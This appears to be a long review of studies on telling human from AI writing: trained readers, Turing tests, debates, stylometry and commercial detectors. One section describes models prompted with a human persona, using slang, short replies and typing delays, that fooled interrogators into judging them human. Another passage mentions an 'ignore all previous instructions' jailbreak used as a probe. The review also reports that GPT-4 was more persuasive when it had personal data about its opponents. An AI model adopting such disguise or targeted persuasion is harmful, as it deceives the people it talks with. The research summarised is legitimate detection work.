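Wang and colleagues summarise the readers' comments as a set of recurring gaps between human and AI text:

- Human texts gave exact numbers, names, places and dates, while AI texts stayed generic.
- AI texts lacked regional, cultural and religious detail, especially in Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese.
- Human texts varied widely in length, structure and emotion, while AI texts followed a formula and kept a neutral or positive tone.
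- AI texts often contained bullet points and formatting symbols.
- AI texts outside English sometimes slipped into other languages.

The researchers note that human texts may have lost their layout during collection and conversion. This weakens the main result, because some readers may have been detecting how a text was processed rather than who wrote it.

The readers then described these gaps to the models in new prompts and asked for specific details, less formulaic structure and more variety. In a survey covering six datasets, they judged that the new texts closed the gap fully or partly in about half the cases. When the same readers repeated the detection task on 13 datasets, their average accuracy was 72.5%. The earlier average of 87.6% covers all 16 datasets, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy fell on each of the 13.

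If all these tasks had used pairs, 72.5% would correspond to about 66% on single texts, which is much closer to the score of ordinary readers than to that of Russell's experts. The readers who scored 72.5% may also have had an advantage, because they had written the new prompts and knew what the models had been asked to do.

Some gaps remained. Kazakh passages now included names and dates but still lacked cultural detail. Arabic tweets expressed more everyday emotion but often ended with irrelevant hashtags. English peer reviews were still uniform in length and structure, and Chinese essays still used the sequence "firstly, then, moreover, finally".

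### How near-chance and near-perfect results can both be true

The difference between readers is the most important explanation. In the first round of Russell's experiment, the weak readers and the experts judged the same articles for the same pay and had to explain every answer. The weak readers were right about 52% of the time and the experts about 95%. Russell and colleagues chose the experts partly for those scores, which exaggerates the gap, but the experts' results in later rounds show that most of it was real. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap in a 2023 experiment by Biyang Guo and colleagues, where frequent users of language models averaged above 90% and other people scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese.

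Knowing a subject well is different from being able to recognize AI-written text about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* includes a study in which eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling AI-written abstracts in their field from human ones.

Length matters too, because a longer text contains more evidence. In the perception model, if each word adds the same amount of independent evidence, the separation *d* between human and AI texts grows with the square root of the length. Going from the Czech experiment's 100 words to 700 would then multiply *d* by about 2.6. On single texts, the estimated accuracy of participants without feedback would rise from 54% to 60%, and that of participants with feedback from 61% to 77%. These estimates are optimistic, because clues in real text repeat and readers miss some of them. They still suggest that length helps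 most when readers already know what to look for, which fits with Russell's weak readers scoring near chance even though they had whole articles.

Pay and time probably help as well, although nobody in these experiments varied them separately. The experts earned $2 per article before bonuses, judged eight to twelve articles an hour and had a week for each set of 60. They also had to write a paragraph about each article, which made it hard to click through without reading. Voting raised the experts' accuracy from 91% to 99.7%, so most of their gain over chance came from their individual judgments.

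The prompt also affects how many signs of AI writing there are to notice. Most of Russell's AI articles came from a plain request for an article, and Wang's results show how much accuracy can fall when the prompt describes the gaps. Raters' success at catching real users may also depend on whether those users try to hide their AI use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human raters with automatic checks for AI-written survey answers. The checks also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected, and the researchers think the raters succeeded mainly because those users didn't try to evade detection.

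Lancaster University in the UK ran a public test in which unselected readers tried to tell whether 15 short, positive hotel reviews were written by humans or AI. The university's *Original editions* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 64.8% among 7,066 people. According to its *Text editions*, the AI prompts ranged from a bare request for a positive review to one that asked for specific details and typing errors. These readers did somewhat better than those in *TURING* but much worse than Russell's experts.

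### What a moderator or reviewer could use

A single expert would be much more useful to a moderator than an ordinary reader. If 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, an expert with the average rates above would flag 87 of them and wrongly flag about 50 human posts. About 63% of the expert's flags would be correct, compared with 14% of an ordinary reader's.

The panel of five wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to about 2.4%. At that rate, the panel would wrongly flag 22 of the 900 honest writers in the same example. A panel that decides on penalties would need a much larger test.

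Manual review would also be expensive. Including bonuses, Russell and colleagues paid $2.82 per reading, or about $14 for five experts to judge one article. At that rate, 1,000 posts would cost $14,100 and take more than 400 hours of reading. Desai and colleagues, whose team includes all three researchers from the Russell study, put the cost of judging 1,000 documents at $376 with the detector Pangram and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model. Russell and colleagues consider manual review impractical for forum moderation but recommend it for high-stakes decisions that need an explanation.

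A moderator could save money by sending the panel only the posts that software has already flagged. With the detector in Schnell's example, the panel would review 140 posts for about $2,000. But the human posts among them would be the ones that most resemble AI writing. If a post triggered the detector because of its vocabulary, the same words could mislead several experts at once, and the panel would be less reliable than it was on ordinary articles.

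Written reasons help an accused author answer a charge, but readers also give reasons for wrong verdicts, and the weak readers were almost as confident as the experts. Overseers therefore need to know how accurate a reader's past verdicts were. Without that record, an accusation is hard to assess. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviewers who accuse books of being AI-written, and leaves open whether they recognise AI text or are mistaken.

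These results are even harder to apply to peer reviewers, because Russell's experts judged general-interest journalism, not technical writing. Wang's team did include English meta-reviews, which summarise other reviewers' opinions of a paper, and accuracy was 99.8%. But that figure comes from one undergraduate comparing pairs, and the AI versions were generated from a one-sentence instruction.

Both studies also used old models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro all date from 2024, and there appears to be no published repeat of the five-expert test with current models. AI prose still has detectable traces, since Desai and colleagues found that frontier models remained accurate on recent stories and often cited features that earlier research had identified. It is less clear whether people can still see those traces. The failures of Experts 2 and 3 suggest that a skilled reader can become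 less accurate when a new model arrives, so anyone relying on such a reader should retest them on text from current models.

The most similar recent test is very small. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one student who knew nothing about the project judged introductions to scientific papers, one at a time. The student identified 24 of the 30 that Claude wrote from a basic prompt, and all 30 that it wrote with guidance on how such introductions usually make their argument. More guidance made the text easier to detect in this test, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because a standard structure makes writing more formulaic.

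## Judges of moral, philosophical and live arguments

Besides an argument's wording, a reader can consider whether the supposed author would hold such a view and whether the reasoning is good. If the author is present, the reader can also question them.

### Picking Daniel Dennett's answer from five

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and kept four of the model's answers to each. They discarded some answers, mainly for length and never for quality. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

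The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, below the 80% that the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48%. The 98 ordinary participants got an average of 1.20 out of five questions right, or 24%.

The experts' score of 51% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. If we extend the perception model used above to five options, their score corresponds to about 77% on pairs, and the ordinary participants' score to about 55%. GPT-3 probably used fewer telltale words than later chatbots, so the experts may have relied more on whether an answer sounded like something Dennett would think.

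The experts couldn't ask follow-up questions, though. Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in the forum discussion *Can you distinguish Daniel Dennett from a computer?*, stressed that the experiment was not a Turing test, and that experts who could talk to the model at length would soon have noticed that it wasn't Dennett. That was reasonable to believe about GPT-3, but it's much less obvious for later models.

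### Moral explanations that readers preferred to human ones

For *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in a philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters chose the best human explanation of each act. OpenAI's GPT-4 explained the same acts, and the researchers always used its first answer. They corrected the grammar in both sets of explanations and removed phrases like "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

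286 American adults first compared two explanations of each act, one written by a human and one by GPT-4, without knowing that an AI had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, agreed with them more, and thought their author was a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Only seven participants suspected that an author was not human.

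The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time on average, and accuracy ranged from 58% for an act of arson to 82% for trying on a shirt in a shop. That average corresponds to roughly 65% accuracy when judging one text at a time, somewhat better than the readers in *TURING*.

Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that people would do no better than chance. They suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers seemed better than the human ones. Their data give only modest support to this plausible explanation. GPT-4's largest lead was on intelligence, where the average participant favoured it in about three more of the ten pairs than they favoured the human. Someone who always labelled the more intelligent-seeming explanation "AI", and guessed when they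 had no preference, would be right only about 65% of the time. The other ratings would have helped even less, so participants probably used other cues too.

The results for the two kinds of act also fit poorly with the idea that quality was the main cue. Participants preferred GPT-4's explanations more strongly for the moral offences, so they should have been better at identifying them there, but they were slightly better for the breaches of convention. This evidence is weak because there were only five acts of each kind.

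Participants may instead have recognised GPT-4's answers by their word choice or length, each of which 70% of participants named as a difference. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the human ones 324, even though the researchers had told it to be brief. However, participants gave these reasons after learning that an AI was involved, so those reasons may be rationalisations. Aharoni and colleagues also cite similar findings on medical advice. In one study, people could tell a model's advice from a human provider's to some extent, and in another, raters considered the model's advice better.

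If overseers treat good reasoning as a sign of AI, the people they wrongly accuse will tend to be the best reasoners. The cue's usefulness also depends on who the human writers are. GPT-4's answers were compared with a few sentences that undergraduates wrote for a course. A moderator on a forum of professional philosophers would see a smaller gap in quality, or none.

### Debating an opponent who may be an AI

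Quality may also have been a cue in live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants each debated either GPT-4 or another person on a topic such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They argued assigned sides and had ten minutes for openings, rebuttals and conclusions. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought their opponent was a human or an AI.

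Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that its style in these debates was easy to spot. But participants recognised human opponents only 52% of the time, no better than chance, and labelled the other 48% "AI". If one opponent in ten were an AI, only about 15% of "AI" labels would be correct, barely more than for the ordinary reader in the worked example.

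A few of those accusations may have been right because the accused participants were using AI tools. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers banned these tools and discarded debates in which they found clear evidence of their use. They looked for that evidence by reading the debates, so their check, like the participants' guesses, relied on people recognizing AI writing and could have missed some.

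GPT-4 used more logical and analytical language than the human debaters, who used "I" and "you" more often and wrote longer text that was easier to read. The human text was longer partly because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. In the moral test the AI's answers were longer, so a reader who learned from that test to expect long AI answers would have been misled in the debates.

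Participants who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they had debated a human. Their odds of greater agreement were 37% higher (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%). Salvi and colleagues offer two explanations but can't tell which is right. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have inferred from strong arguments that their opponent was a machine.

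*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment that casts some doubt on the first explanation. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model, which the researchers presented as either an AI or an expert. The label made no significant difference to how much participants changed their minds. Unlike Salvi's participants, they were discussing their own beliefs rather than an assigned side. Still, the result makes it more likely that Salvi's participants took a good argument as a sign of AI.

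Recognising the AI did little to protect people from being persuaded by it. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than in debates between people. They were still 70% higher after adjusting for what participants believed about their opponent. Without the personal information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person. The paper originally reported that the information had a significant effect, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim after the researchers found a calculation error.

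### Turing tests, with and without a persona

Unlike a Turing test, the moral test and the debates did not require GPT-4 to pass for human. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both of which are meant to seem human, and then decides which is which.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Interrogators talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators were paying attention.

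All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given useful facts such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona. The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) includes the version used with Prolific participants. This persona is a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't try hard to seem human and doesn't know a great deal. The prompt tells the model to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and usually reply in fewer than five words. The software also delayed each message to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

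The table shows how often interrogators correctly chose the human. The last column comes from a later experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 83% | 75% | – |
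| GPT-4.5, no persona | 72% | 58% | – |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 74% | 53% | – |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 55% | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 31% | 24% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 41% |

Across both groups, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right 64% of the time without the persona and 27% with it. The persona replaced most of the habits that give chatbots away, including long answers, tidy punctuation and a readiness to answer any question. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models, so the results overstate how well a casual attempt at disguise would work. They are a better guide to how well a determined deceiver would do, since that person could also try several prompts and keep the best.

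A score of 27% is far below chance, so interrogators must have noticed a real difference between the witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen propose that people compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AIs behave, and that GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Hancock worried that developers would tune models to produce the cues that readers trust, and here a page of instructions was enough to produce them. The human witnesses had no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

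Other tests fit the view that people detect AIs' default style. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told humans from AIs with 72% accuracy, and the AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as the human ones. A public game described in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) gave its bots personas, and its more than 1.5 million players recognised the bots only 60% of the time in two-minute chats.

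### Which questions helped

Asking questions helps interrogators only if the questions are useful. They made small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, in 61% of the five-minute games, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. These experiments therefore measure how well people can recognise an AI in casual conversation. They are weaker evidence about what a philosopher or an examiner could learn by pressing someone on an argument.

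The most accurate interrogators either typed something strange or nonsensical, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either strategy, and Jones and Bergen note that those who did may have been more skilful. Questions about the weather or human experiences were least effective, probably because models are trained on so many descriptions of both. Ignorance was one of the better clues, and interrogators were often right when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that any AI should know. The instruction for the AI's persona not to show off knowledge would weaken that clue.

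Undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific participants did. They were also more accurate, but this was true for nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions may not be the reason. The human witnesses were fellow students, and sharing a campus, a culture and slang with them may have helped more. GPT-4.5 with its persona still fooled the undergraduates in 69% of games.

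More time may help slightly. Among Prolific participants, accuracy against Llama with the persona was 35% in five minutes and 44% in fifteen, which is still no better than guessing. The two experiments used different people, and the difference could easily be chance. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked participants to identify human conversations among AI imitations of social media discussions, found no significant effect of conversation length on accuracy.

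Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in these experiments. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found the opposite in an earlier public test, where people who knew more about language models or had played more games did better. The five experts in Russell's experiment are a reason to keep testing skilled judges, since frequent use alone didn't make someone a good reader there either. Jones and Bergen didn't recruit anyone with that kind of experience, and they propose testing experts, paying for accuracy and giving interrogators feedback.

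### Questioning someone you know

A supervisor or editor often knows the person whose work they are checking, as the experts knew Dennett's work, and can also question that person. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this combination with their "Personal Imitation Game". They built a system from a language model and ten years of one researcher's private messages. Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues then chatted with both the researcher and the system in the same text chat and tried to identify the real person.

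The researcher's friends were right in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not distinguishable from chance, but with so few rounds the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so friends could still be quite good at this. In ten further rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and it won seven. The rules also kept interrogators from asking their most useful questions, such as what they had given the researcher for a birthday, by requiring everyone to discuss an invented emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

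Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances and strangers ranked replies by how likely they were to have come from a particular person. AI imitations did much better with strangers than with acquaintances. There was a similar gap between Dennett experts and ordinary participants, so knowing the author probably helps, though it is far from sufficient.

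An author who answers an editor's questions by text can paste each one into a chatbot, which puts the editor in much the same position as Jones and Bergen's interrogators. A phone call is harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, listeners judged the most convincing voice system human only 38% of the time. But they also mistook 13% of the human speakers in English, and 30% of those in Chinese, for machines. Even when the voice is human, the author could be reading a chatbot's answer aloud.

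## Software that judges authorship from style

Stylometry is much older than chatbots. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a statistical study of who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers. Early methods like theirs chose between a few named authors, while most current detectors look for patterns common to the writing of many language models.

### Function words and Burrows's Delta

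Writers use words such as "the", "of" and "but" largely without thinking, whatever their topic. In 2002 John Burrows proposed comparing texts by how often such words appear. His method, Delta, originally used the 150 most frequent ones, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012).

Delta first converts each word's frequency into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for a collection of texts. Without this step, very common words like "the" would outweigh all the others. Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts *Q* and *A* over *n* words:

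$$\Delta(Q,A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i(Q) - z_i(A)|$$

Suppose a teacher has a disputed essay, some earlier essays by the student and some essays by a chatbot. The table gives invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed essay | Student | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (1.0) | 64 (0.5) | 72 (1.5) |
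| of | 30 | 5 | 35 (1.0) | 32.5 (0.5) | 36 (1.2) |
| but | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 (−1.0) | 5 (0.0) | 2.9 (−1.4) |

The disputed essay differs from the student's writing by 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so Delta is 0.67. It differs from the chatbot's by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, so Delta is 0.37, and the chatbot is the closer match. But one of the two candidates will always be closer, even if someone else wrote the essay. The student may also have written it while trying out a more formal style.

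Converting a distance like this into a percentage can make weak evidence look conclusive. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), which applies Delta to a biblical dispute, gives each candidate a probability proportional to $e^{-c\Delta}$ and sets *c* to 20 to spread the values out. With that setting, the chatbot's probability in our example is 99.8%. If *c* were 1, the same word counts would give 57%.

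### Perplexity, DetectGPT and Binoculars

Perplexity, the measure of predictability introduced earlier, requires no writing samples from the suspects. It requires only a language model that gives the probability *p* of each of the text's *N* words, given the words before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if every word had been one of four equally likely options. If the writer replaces the second word with one with a probability of 1/32, perplexity rises to 8. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is low enough. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much predictability varies within a text, according to the news site The Decoder.

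Low perplexity is poor evidence on its own because some human writing is predictable too, such as a legal formula or an essay in simple English. In 2023 Eric Mitchell and colleagues proposed DetectGPT, which compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model replaces short stretches of the text to produce many variants, and the software calculates

$$d(x) = \ln p(x) - \text{average of } \ln p(\tilde{x})$$

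where *x* is the original and the x̃ are the variants. A model tends to choose likely words, so most changes to its text make the text less probable and *d* is large. Changes to human text are more likely to go either way, so *d* is closer to zero. Mitchell's team called this a test of curvature because AI text tends to sit near a peak, where probability falls away in every direction.

Another problem is that the overseer rarely has the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a beekeeper on Mars, the words are predictable given the request but surprising without it, so perplexity is misleadingly high. Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with Binoculars, which uses two similar models and calculates a ratio:

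$$B = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity})}{\ln(\text{cross-perplexity})}$$

Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predicted words are, on average, according to the other model. A strange topic raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so a low value of *B* is better evidence of AI writing than low perplexity.

### Trained classifiers and the footprint of AI writing

Pangram and many other detectors are *trained classifiers*. Their developers collect texts labeled as human or AI-written and adjust the software until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The developers don't have to specify which features of the text the software should use, and often nobody can identify them afterwards.

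Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used a much simpler classifier so that they could see what it relied on. They measured 14 features of each text, such as sentence length and punctuation, and trained a logistic regression on them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{14} x_{14})$$

Here each *x* is a feature's standardised value, each *w* is that feature's learned weight, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers used about 45,000 texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. People wrote roughly 5,000 of them, and eight openly available models wrote the rest.

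Two features were useful almost everywhere. *Lexical diversity* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. *Entropy* measures how evenly a text spreads its use across its vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

where *p(w)* is word *w*'s share of the text. "The cat saw the dog" has a lexical diversity of 4/5 and an entropy of 1.92 bits. "A cat saw the dog" repeats nothing, so its diversity is 1 and its entropy is 2.32 bits. AI texts averaged two standard deviations above human texts on diversity and one above on entropy. This doesn't contradict the finding that AI text is predictable, since a model can avoid repeating itself and still choose the likeliest word each time.

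The classifier was right 91.7% of the time across all models and domains. Accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 95.8% within single domains but varied more between models, from 99.1% for the small Qwen 7B to 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Lexical diversity did not help the classifier on GPT-OSS 120B.

Shan and colleagues also tested detection on two newer commercial models, and accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. If errors were equally common on human and AI text and one text in ten came from GPT-5.4 mini, only 29% of flags would be correct. These models may not be that much harder to detect, though, because something about the smaller follow-up tests may have lowered the scores. In another follow-up test, accuracy on Llama 8B was about 81%, compared with 97.8% in the main experiment.

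Other evidence also suggests that models share a style. *Biber's dimensions* are a linguist's scales for describing kinds of writing. One of them measures how much a text tells a story. Most of the 16 models in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* shifted prose in similar directions on these scales, for example from personal involvement towards dense information.

### AI editing leaves a different trace

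Shan and colleagues then had three models edit 1,000 human texts, with edits ranging from grammar correction to restructuring, and analysed 273,420 of the edited versions. Diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell, whereas both should have risen if editing were simply a weaker form of generation. By far the most consistent change was a fall in *lexical density*, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. It fell by 3.1 times the standard deviation of the change, which would mean a fall in about 99.9% of the texts if the changes followed a bell curve.

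The simple classifier was much worse at separating edited texts from human ones (an AUROC of 0.80) than at separating fully generated texts from human ones (0.97), probably because people differ so much in lexical density. An editor with both the draft and the final version could see the drop in density, but someone with only the final version can't know whether its density is low because of AI or because the author always writes that way.

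EditLens, a neural classifier designed to measure AI editing, did better, with an AUROC of 0.97. It caught 91% of the edited texts at a false positive rate of 5%, which is still far too high for penalties. The trace that editing left also depended on the model, since GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy instead of lowering it.

### Four detectors and the choice of a threshold

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent evaluation from the University of Chicago, tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with an open detector, RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on output from GPT-2. The evaluation used 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set.

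At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages, which made it useless at that threshold.

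Comparing detectors at the same threshold is unfair, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on every detector. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a *policy cap*. The overseer decides the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within it on a sample of human texts, and compares how many AI texts each detector misses. The table gives the share missed under three caps, from the easiest model to detect to the hardest.

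| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

GPTZero performs excellently when its false positive rate is capped at 1%, but it is useless when the cap is 0.5%. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have scored at or near the top of its scale, level with the AI texts. A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging those 14 would also miss the AI texts. A university could therefore use GPTZero if it accepted one false accusation per 100 human-written passages, but not if it accepted only one per 200.

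Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to compare the detectors, which makes every detector look more accurate than it would on new passages. The best threshold also varied with genre. For Pangram, it was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a threshold chosen for one may work poorly on the other. Even with no errors in 1,992 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to about 0.19%. Jabarian and Imas also tried capping the false positive rate at 0.01%, but that is less than one passage in their sample, so the test couldn't show whether any detector met the cap.

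Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. Pangram wrongly labeled up to 2.5% of the human-written ones in a genre as AI-written, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages.

### False accusations, in 2023 and since

Earlier results were much worse. Seven detectors in Liang's 2023 study flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, and the worst flagged nearly 98%, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The review also describes false positives in academic writing, especially in literature reviews, perhaps because their formal, formulaic style resembles a model's.

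*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation that reproduces Liang's study, identifies low perplexity as the likely cause. Perplexity was unusually low in the essays that all seven detectors flagged, probably because the writers used a smaller vocabulary. To test this, the team asked ChatGPT to make the non-native speakers' word choices sound more native, and the detectors then flagged far fewer of their essays. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary.

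Fortune (2023) reported that Liang's team warned strongly against using detectors to assess students, especially non-native speakers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that groups of writers may also differ in subject, discipline and personal habits, so a gap between them needn't come from language ability. The vocabulary experiment is a good answer to this objection because it changed the wording of the same essays.

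Later tests of the best detectors are much more reassuring. The Decoder reports that Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts as human in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. In the largest test, by Desai and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI-written. That total apparently includes all 657 essays by English learners in their collection. If so, the 95% confidence interval for Pangram's false positive rate on such essays extends to about 0.6%, roughly a hundredth of the 2023 average. The essays were already public, though, and a detector might do better on texts it was trained on.

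Even if detectors have a low average error rate, they could still misjudge some groups more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes anecdotal reports that both people and software mistake autistic people's writing for AI output.

### Frontier models that judge a single text

In May 2026, someone accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether an AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. The author was later cleared. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta consulted Claude only a few months too early, because general-purpose models can now match specialised detectors.

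In their study, from November 2026, each model read one text at a time without web access, other tools or writing samples. The model had to judge separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas, and estimate the AI's share of each from 0 to 1. It also had to quote from the text, explain what each quotation suggested, and identify the evidence that decided its verdict. Ten models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. All 72 models in the study judged a smaller sample of 860.

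Co-author Bradley Emi works at Pangram, which gave the team free credits. This is a reason for some caution, although the main finding, that rival products do as well as Pangram, does little to promote the company.

The table shows how often each system judged the prose correctly. Any text that a model had edited counts as AI prose. The last column uses the 9,687 English texts whose human authorship the researchers trusted.

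| System | All human texts | Fully AI texts | Human texts edited by AI | False positive rate, trusted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek, the cheap open model, looks nearly as good as the others unless AI texts are rare. If one text in 100 is AI-written, about 91% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags are correct, compared with only about 30% of DeepSeek's.

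The first and last columns imply different false positive rates because the researchers excluded 2,002 human texts from the last one. These included all non-English texts, which they suspected of involving machine translation, and some contaminated web pages. GPT-6.1 Sol must have flagged roughly 5% of the excluded texts. Some of those flags may have been correct, but the 0.1% rate may not hold for writing in other languages.

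Accuracy has improved quickly. On prose in the smaller sample, averaged over the different combinations of human and AI work, it rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Better prompts explain little of this gain. When the researchers developed their prompt on about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on prose was 88.3% with a bare question and 89.8% with the final, detailed prompt. A teacher with no technical training could therefore get most of the benefit by asking the model a bare question.

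The models might have done well because these public datasets were in their training data. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested two models on 200 stories that appeared after the models were trained, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also used 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. Four leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of these, but they flagged as AI-written 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram called human. For the three models in the table above, this false-flag rate is at least 30 times the rate on trusted texts.

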